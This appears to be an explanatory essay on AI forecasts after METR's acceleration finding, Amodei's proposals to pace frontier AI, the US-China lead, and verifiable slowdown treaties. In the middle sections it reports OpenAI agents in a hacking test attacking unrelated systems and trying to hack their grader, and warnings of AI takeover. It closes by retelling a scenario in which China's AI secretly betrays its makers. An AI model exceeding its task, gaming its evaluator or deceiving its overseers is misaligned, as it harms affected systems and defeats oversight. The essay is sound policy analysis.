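After weighing these results with other evidence, the update's forecasters all expected an SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that a TED-AI, the broader system that could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Lifland's earlier median for an SAR was about 2030.

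### Working through the automation index

The forecast based on Anthropic's automation levels is the easiest to reproduce roughly. A simple version puts the share of work that Claude leads at 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. If growth is linear, the share rises by 25 percentage points every six months. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near universal use. On the usual version of that curve, the odds (the share Claude leads divided by the share it doesn't) grow by the same factor in each period. The odds rose from 1:99 in February to 26:74 in August, an increase of about 35-fold.

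| Shape of the trend | Claude leads 50% | Claude leads 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | February 2027 | About December 2027 |
| S-shaped curve | October 2026 | February 2027 |

Both trends fit the two published figures perfectly, but they reach 90% about ten months apart. The straight line matches the AI Futures Project's date of late 2027. Benjamin Todd, who also extrapolated Anthropic's data, expected Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and thought nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The S-shaped curve is easier to test, because it implies that Claude was already leading half the work in October.

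Reaching 90% would still not amount to an SAR, because the index counts work that Claude leads under human supervision. The remaining tenth might include deciding what the company should research, and if Claude did that badly, leading the other nine-tenths would not be enough.

### Christiano's warning and Mowshowitz's lower estimate

Paul Christiano, who in 2014 doubted that one project could outgrow the rest of the world, gave three days of talks in response to the new evidence. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted very rapid progress very soon and warned that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano wants developers to pause until they are much better at securing AI and aligning it (making it pursue the goals people intend). Lifland also feared that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

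These warnings are that AI might harm everyone, including the country that builds it. If Christiano is right about the danger, a lead of a few months would help a country little unless it used that time to make AI safe.

Mowshowitz thought many people had overreacted to METR's findings. He put the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and objected to treating full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028, even if nobody slowed down. He had already shortened his timelines because he believed much of what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. He thought people who changed their forecasts a lot in November should have done so months earlier.

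Mowshowitz's estimate is not far from the AI Futures Project's, since "likely" in 2027 could mean any probability above 50%. They differ more on what to prepare for. He advised against plans that need more time than 2027 allows, but also against plans that would fail if nothing dramatic happened that year.

### Was it a jump or a lasting acceleration?

METR's graph has few recent points, and several are for models that Anthropic had not released. The newest, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. These models matter to the result. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had given an overall acceleration of 1.7, and adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. (This 1.7 includes every cause, unlike the AI Futures Project's figure for AI alone.)

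Some of these points may also not be independent. The reader who redrew the graph noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each had the same date as a public model and a score only 1.6 to 1.7 points different, and suspected that each pair came from the same initial training. Two versions of one model provide less evidence about the trend than two models built separately.

A single large improvement at Anthropic would also make the year's average pace look faster, even if progress then returned to normal. The obvious candidate is Mythos, a line of models more powerful than Anthropic's earlier Opus line. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal models rule it out. On the redrawn graph, a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the data quite well. If AI caused 80% of that lasting increase,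 its contribution would be a factor of 1.5, and forecasts based on 1.7 would be somewhat too early.

The starting point could also mislead, because METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. The figure of 1.4 for all developers partly supports this, though it is still an acceleration.

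The index consists mostly of tasks that a computer can check, and AI has improved fastest at such tasks. METR found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed an automatic test. An SAR would also have to choose good research questions, a skill that no benchmark can check quickly. METR therefore limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks.

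Naam's figures don't necessarily contradict METR's, because AI can double a company's pace by helping its researchers even if it can't do a long project unsupervised. OpenAI's slow progress on real tasks is therefore weak evidence against the acceleration METR found. It is stronger evidence against an SAR in 2027, because an SAR has to do the whole job without people.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

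METR's main figure is how much faster Anthropic was progressing in October. A self-sustaining intelligence explosion requires that figure to keep rising. In one version of their calculation, Lifland and colleagues used the November figure of 1.7 and also assumed that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026. This version gave later dates for an SAR than using the November figure alone, because it implied slower growth than their model usually produced.

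AI's extra contribution to progress rose from 0.2 times the historical pace in May to 0.7 times in November, but two figures are too few to show how the pace will change. If the contribution kept growing 3.5-fold every six months, progress would be almost ten times the historical pace by November 2027. If it rose by another 0.5 every six months instead, progress would be only 2.7 times the historical pace. If something held research back, the pace could remain at 1.7 times.

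A shortage of chips for experiments could limit how much AI speeds up research. A project might once have taken ten weeks, six for people to plan it and write the code and four for computers to run it. AI that did the people's part instantly would cut the project to four weeks, making it two and a half times as fast, but no improvement in coding could speed it up further. A company already working at twice its old pace would be close to this limit. It could get past the limit only by running fewer or smaller experiments, buying more chips or using its chips more efficiently.

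METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check the part of METR's work that matters most for forecasting 2027.

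On 20 November METR published new results for publicly available models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested abilities that could help speed up AI research and concluded that these abilities were growing quickly but becoming harder to measure. Outsiders can check public models more easily, but these models are poor evidence about the acceleration inside Anthropic, which shows most clearly in models the company hadn't released.

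### One company and the race with China

All of this evidence on acceleration comes from Anthropic, and nobody has published an equally detailed outside assessment of OpenAI, Google or any Chinese company. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, later than most of the AI Futures Project's dates. A forecast of an SAR in 2027 could be right even if only Anthropic is accelerating, but the effect on the race with China depends on whether the other companies are too.

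Suppose Chinese companies are 7 months behind and continue at the old pace while Anthropic moves twice as fast. In a year, Anthropic would make 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the Chinese companies would make 12, so the gap would grow from 7 months' worth to 19. If the Chinese companies also doubled their pace, the gap would stay at 7 months' worth, which they could cover in 3.5 months.

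Chinese companies may find it hard to speed up as much, since they have weaker models to help them and fewer chips for experiments. But they could learn Anthropic's methods through theft, hiring or published research. McCandlish's fear of giving others a roadmap suggests that Anthropic thinks other companies could copy at least part of what is speeding it up.

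## Whether America can slow down and stay ahead

Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down nearly two months before METR reported that the company was improving its models twice as fast as before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI's capabilities without stopping it. He had argued for an American lead since 2024 and still wanted one, so he had to explain how the United States could slow down without losing that lead to China.

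Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents being tested on their hacking skills had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

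He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 he believed that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wanted companies to use the time to run their operations more carefully, align their models better, learn to see what happens inside them, and improve their tests.

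He also thought the lead over China limited how far democracies could slow down. In a passage Qian quotes, he warned that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead. He says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By his figures, the United States could delay by a year at most without losing its lead, unless its slowdown also slowed China.

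### What Amodei asks of companies and the law

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access their employees have, which Anthropic agreed to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with some relief from antitrust law to allow those discussions. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

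On 30 November he turned to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains the five principles he wants in law:

- Companies must assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell.
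- Government agencies or authorised outsiders must test models and be able to block dangerous ones.
- Every frontier company must accept embedded evaluators.
- A new model must wait 60 to 90 days before it can help build its successor.
- Regulators must be able to block training or release when a model's safeguards lag behind its abilities.

He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would have little effect while each generation of models takes a long time to build, and much more if AI shortened the cycle. The table shows the pace that would remain if all work on the next model stopped during the wait:

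| Time to build a generation without waiting | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 1 month | 68% | 33% | 25% |

The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version, with an exception for safety work. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security.

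Companies have little incentive to go much further than this on their own. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's first essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. But Google still released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

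A law would bind companies that won't slow down voluntarily, but it could also protect the largest ones from competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that small companies could not afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence, since Anthropic will pay one of them, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These are good reasons to have public inspectors and to apply the rules only to the most capable models, but they don't show whether the United States can slow down and stay ahead.

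### How quickly a slowdown would use up the lead

The lead can be measured in months of progress at the pace before the slowdown, and each country's later pace as a fraction of that one. Then

months until China draws level = lead ÷ (China's pace − America's pace).

Suppose America leads by seven months, the average gap between released American and Chinese models, and then halves its pace. If China's pace doesn't change, the lead lasts 7 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 14 months. If China's pace falls by a quarter because it has less to copy, the lead lasts 7 ÷ (0.75 − 0.5) = 28 months. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody knows how much China would slow.

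How long the slowdown delays dangerous AI matters more for safety. In 14 months at half speed, American companies make seven months' worth of progress, so they reach any level of ability seven months later than they otherwise would. The table shows this delay in brackets.

| American pace | China's pace unchanged | China's pace down by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 28 months (7 gained) | The lead never runs out |
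| Half | 14 months (7 gained) | 28 months (14 gained) |
| A quarter | 9 months (7 gained) | 14 months (10.5 gained) |
| Complete pause | 7 months (7 gained) | 9 months (9 gained) |

If China's pace doesn't change, the time gained equals the lead however sharply the United States slows down, so Amodei's limit is exactly right. If China slows too, the limit no longer holds, and a mild American slowdown gains more time than a sharp one. The right-hand column probably overstates the time gained from mild slowdowns, though, because China would have nearly as much to copy as before and might hardly slow at all.

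### What timelines do to the lead

Rapid self-improvement could make the same lead run out much sooner. Suppose AI has made research four times as fast in both countries, and the United States then halves its pace. A lead equal to seven months of research at the old speed would last 7 ÷ (4 − 2) = 3.5 months, and the slowdown would delay dangerous AI by less than two months. If China also slowed by a quarter, the lead would last seven months and the delay would be three and a half months.

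But if American research had become four times as fast and Chinese research had not, American companies could halve their speed and still make twice as much progress as Chinese ones. Their lead would grow throughout the slowdown. So America might risk the least by slowing down soon after its companies automate their research, provided that China can't quickly do the same.

Now suppose AGI would arrive in 2050 at the present pace. Halving American progress for 14 months would use up today's lead by early 2028 and delay AGI by seven months. Either country could still pull ahead in the 22 years that remained, so today's lead would hardly affect who was first. There would also be less reason to slow down now, because researchers might learn little from today's models about systems built decades later. Amodei made a similar objection to a pause in 2023.

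On a long timeline, chip supply would matter more than a few months' difference between models. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* discusses a projection that stopping exports of chipmaking tools now could leave China producing about a hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. If American and Chinese companies' computing power differed by the same ratio, the Institute for Progress's formula would give an American lead of almost 22 months, before accounting for any copying. The formula is based on past progress, so it may not hold that far ahead, and China would have more than two decades to develop its own tools.

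### Whether China would slow down too

In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed its own. It calls distillation and China's other ways of learning from American companies "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. It estimates that without drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States instead of 6 to 7.

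ChinaTalk considers two policies. The first would limit what companies can use to build models, such as computing power or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind by less than one might expect.

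Each halving of American computing power would shorten the lead over China by about 3.25 months, according to the Institute for Progress's formula. If the true lead is nine months, counting models that American companies haven't released, it would shrink to just under six months if those companies gave up half their computing power, and to two and a half if they gave up three-quarters. China would overtake them if they gave up seven-eighths. This may overstate the loss, because it assumes that China would still gain as much from following American companies as it did before.

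Limits on automated research are harder to assess, because the formula comes from a period when AI did little research. On METR's figures, Anthropic would still progress slightly faster than its old pace without any help from AI, so it wouldn't lose ground to a Chinese company still working at that pace, but it would to one that had automated its own research.

Under the second policy, American companies would keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing their models. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. If drafting is worth six months to China and American companies delay their releases by an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh material to learn from. The gap between the two countries' public models might hardly change.

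ChinaTalk accepts that delaying releases isn't the same as pacing AI development. A delay would give testers more time before criminals or careless customers could misuse a model, but it wouldn't slow a company that was using the model internally to build a stronger one. Hackers could also steal an unreleased model's weights.

The argument that an American slowdown would also slow China depends heavily on Chinese copying of American AI, which American companies are trying to stop. OpenAI says that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. If such defences work, China will slow down whether or not the United States does, which would widen the American lead. But an American slowdown would then do less to slow China further, so adding the full benefits of the defences and the slowdown would overstate their combined effect.

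The defences probably won't stop all copying. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers in China who give customers access to Claude through foreign servers, and some of them sell the customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its coding, one of the skills AI most needs to improve itself. MiniMax, which concentrated on coding agents, used about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in February.

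Overall, ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without waiting for an agreement with China. This is well supported for modest restrictions, since China is about half a year behind even in the estimates that leave out unreleased models. The evidence is much weaker for a long or severe slowdown, because the outcome would depend on how Chinese companies innovate when they have less to follow, which no one has yet observed.

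### The advantage in chips

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's lead in models matters less than its advantage in computing power, which he puts at nine to one. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Because research doesn't divide neatly among more workers or experiments, he expects the extra computing power to make research only about 1.9 times as fast. That would still let the American company use up some of its lead and win it back later.

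Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and China uses half of its unit for research. If one American company matched that research effort, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other work and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. If four American companies each matched it, the ratio would still be 14 to one. Parrack thinks this advantage would be enough for the United States to run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker.

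He also argues that a slowdown might lose less time than it seems, since failed training runs and safety incidents have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. He considers objections, including that China might pool its chips while American companies couldn't, and that export controls might fail. The second is especially serious for his argument, because America's advantage in chips is of little use if Washington allows them to be sold to China.

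### How far ahead is far enough?

Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need". Qian asked people in Washington how large that was, and nobody had a clear answer. Some wanted stricter export controls so that the country would feel comfortable enough to slow down, but they couldn't say when it would feel that way. Qian argues that the fear of China is partly psychological, and that a bigger lead won't remove it because people will always find another Chinese strength to worry about.

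Many of those strengths help little with frontier AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. China also trains many researchers, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones. Qian concludes that neither talent nor electricity would much affect who led during a slowdown.

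Trump's own words support Qian. In September he put the American lead at a year or more and still refused to put on the brakes. But fear doesn't prevent a government from choosing a number in advance. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the lead it would need to gain a chosen amount of time at half speed:

| Time wanted for safety | Lead needed if China's pace is unchanged | Lead needed if it falls by a quarter |
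|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1 year | 12 months | 6 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 12 months |

Anthropic is aiming for a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028. America would need a lead that long to gain the year or two Amodei mentions if China didn't slow down at all. If China slowed by a quarter, today's lead would be enough to gain a year.

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, questions what such a lead would achieve. Amodei warned that China could use a lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and trained soldiers. He asks which abilities the leading country would be ahead in, whether they would work outside a benchmark, whether the other side could counter them, and how long the advantage would last. He accepts that democracies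 need strong AI and can't simply stop developing it.

His questions apply equally to an American lead. If a seven-month lead doesn't let the United States dominate China, a two-month lead after an American slowdown shouldn't let China dominate the United States. Amodei could reply that a small lead might grow quickly once AI improves itself, and that a dictatorship would use its lead more ruthlessly. But rapid self-improvement would also make AI harder to control. Bauschard points out that Amodei fears AI might escape its makers' control, yet seems to assume that Chinese AI would obey Beijing.

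Like Katzke and Futerman, Bauschard worries that a larger lead could provoke an attack. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if China thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI.

### The case for a large margin

The best argument for a large margin is that nobody knows exactly how big the lead is. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. A government that planned to use seven months of lead would make a serious mistake if the lead were really four. A larger margin would leave room for bad estimates and for Chinese breakthroughs.

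A lead might also help the United States reach an agreement. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the lead to gain more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the country should build a lead and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. Anthropic says a close race would be destabilising.

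These arguments assume that the lead would survive and that someone would use it for safety. But the lead might not survive theft. Suppose the United States halves its pace with a seven-month lead, and China steals its best model six months later. The theft immediately erases the remaining four months of lead, and would have erased a 24-month lead just as quickly. If American companies continue at half speed for another four months before they discover the theft, they end up two months behind.

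A large lead in models therefore offers little protection against theft, far less than better security would. An advantage in chips also helps, because a thief with a ninth of the computing power can run far fewer copies of a stolen model. Parrack argues that pacing would give companies time to improve their security, although it would also give thieves more time to break in.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, questions the 2028 deadline behind Anthropic's goal. It points out that Amodei had earlier placed the decisive moment in 2026 or 2027 and asks why the date has moved. If the deadline keeps moving, a country could keep extending its lead without ever using it to slow down.

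### Agreements that could replace a lead

A lead would matter less if America and China both slowed down. Amodei's first essay describes four levels of agreement between them, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he models on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union.

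Others want to prohibit superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban until the public strongly supported superintelligence and there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a possible version of such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The AI Futures Project described a third kind of deal in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China hand enforcement to an AI that they design together.

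| Agreement | What inspectors must verify | What happens if a party cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit on self-improvement | How much AI each country uses to build its next models, and how fast they improve | It gains ground until others notice and speed up again |
| MIRI's ban | Where advanced chips are, what they compute, and whether researchers are doing forbidden work | Other parties intervene, with force as a last resort |
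| Shared AI in *AI 2027* | That the AI follows the treaty, that new chips run nothing else, and that the old chips are gone | The new chips shut down |

The speed limit would be hard to verify. SALT limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. But The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering everyday questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because inspectors couldn't reliably detect them from a distance.

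Jeremie Harris made a similar point in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. He thinks a treaty is impossible because the Senate would have to ratify it, and he says nobody yet has the technology to confirm that China has stopped. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate only after an AI disaster kills many people. The Senate may be less of an obstacle than he suggests, since Congress approved the 1972 SALT limits on offensive missiles by joint resolution, which doesn't need a two-thirds vote. The lack of verification technology is a more serious problem, and Fist and colleagues want the government to speed up its development now.

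A lead would make imperfect inspections less dangerous for the United States. If both countries agreed to halve their pace and China secretly returned to full speed, China would need 14 months to close a seven-month gap, which would give inspectors that long to catch it. If AI had already made research four times as fast, they would have three and a half months. Because China would start behind, it would have no such protection against American cheating and might demand stricter inspections or compensation.

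The New Indian Express also reports on a KU Leuven and Future of Life Institute model of a race between two countries. In one version, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but having fewer chips doesn't stop it. Sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing could therefore do more to bring about an agreement than export controls, although having fewer chips would still slow a country that intended to cheat.

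One advantage of MIRI's ban is that inspectors could look for any large training run instead of measuring how fast AI was improving itself. The draft would forbid training that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which is probably less than OpenAI used for GPT-4, and would require countries to register even fairly small groups of advanced chips. But a fixed limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, a permitted run after five years could match one that used about 180 times as much computing on the first day. The draft therefore also restricts research, which would be much harder for inspectors to monitor than chips.

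Enforcing a ban could also be dangerous, because a country might bomb a data centre that it wrongly believed was building superintelligence. Supporters can answer that an unregulated race carries the same danger, as the debate about sabotage showed, and that inspectors would at least give governments better evidence. Paul Christiano has called for a pause until developers can secure and align AI much better. That pause would need similar checks if it applied to other countries.

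In *AI 2027*, each country's most advanced AI helps design the shared system, called Consensus-1, and both countries destroy their old chips once they have enough new ones. The new chips work as promised, but the treaty is a sham. China's AI, which Chinese leaders relied on to negotiate and check the treaty, has secretly agreed to betray its makers in exchange for resources in distant space. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said they did not endorse many of the choices in this ending.
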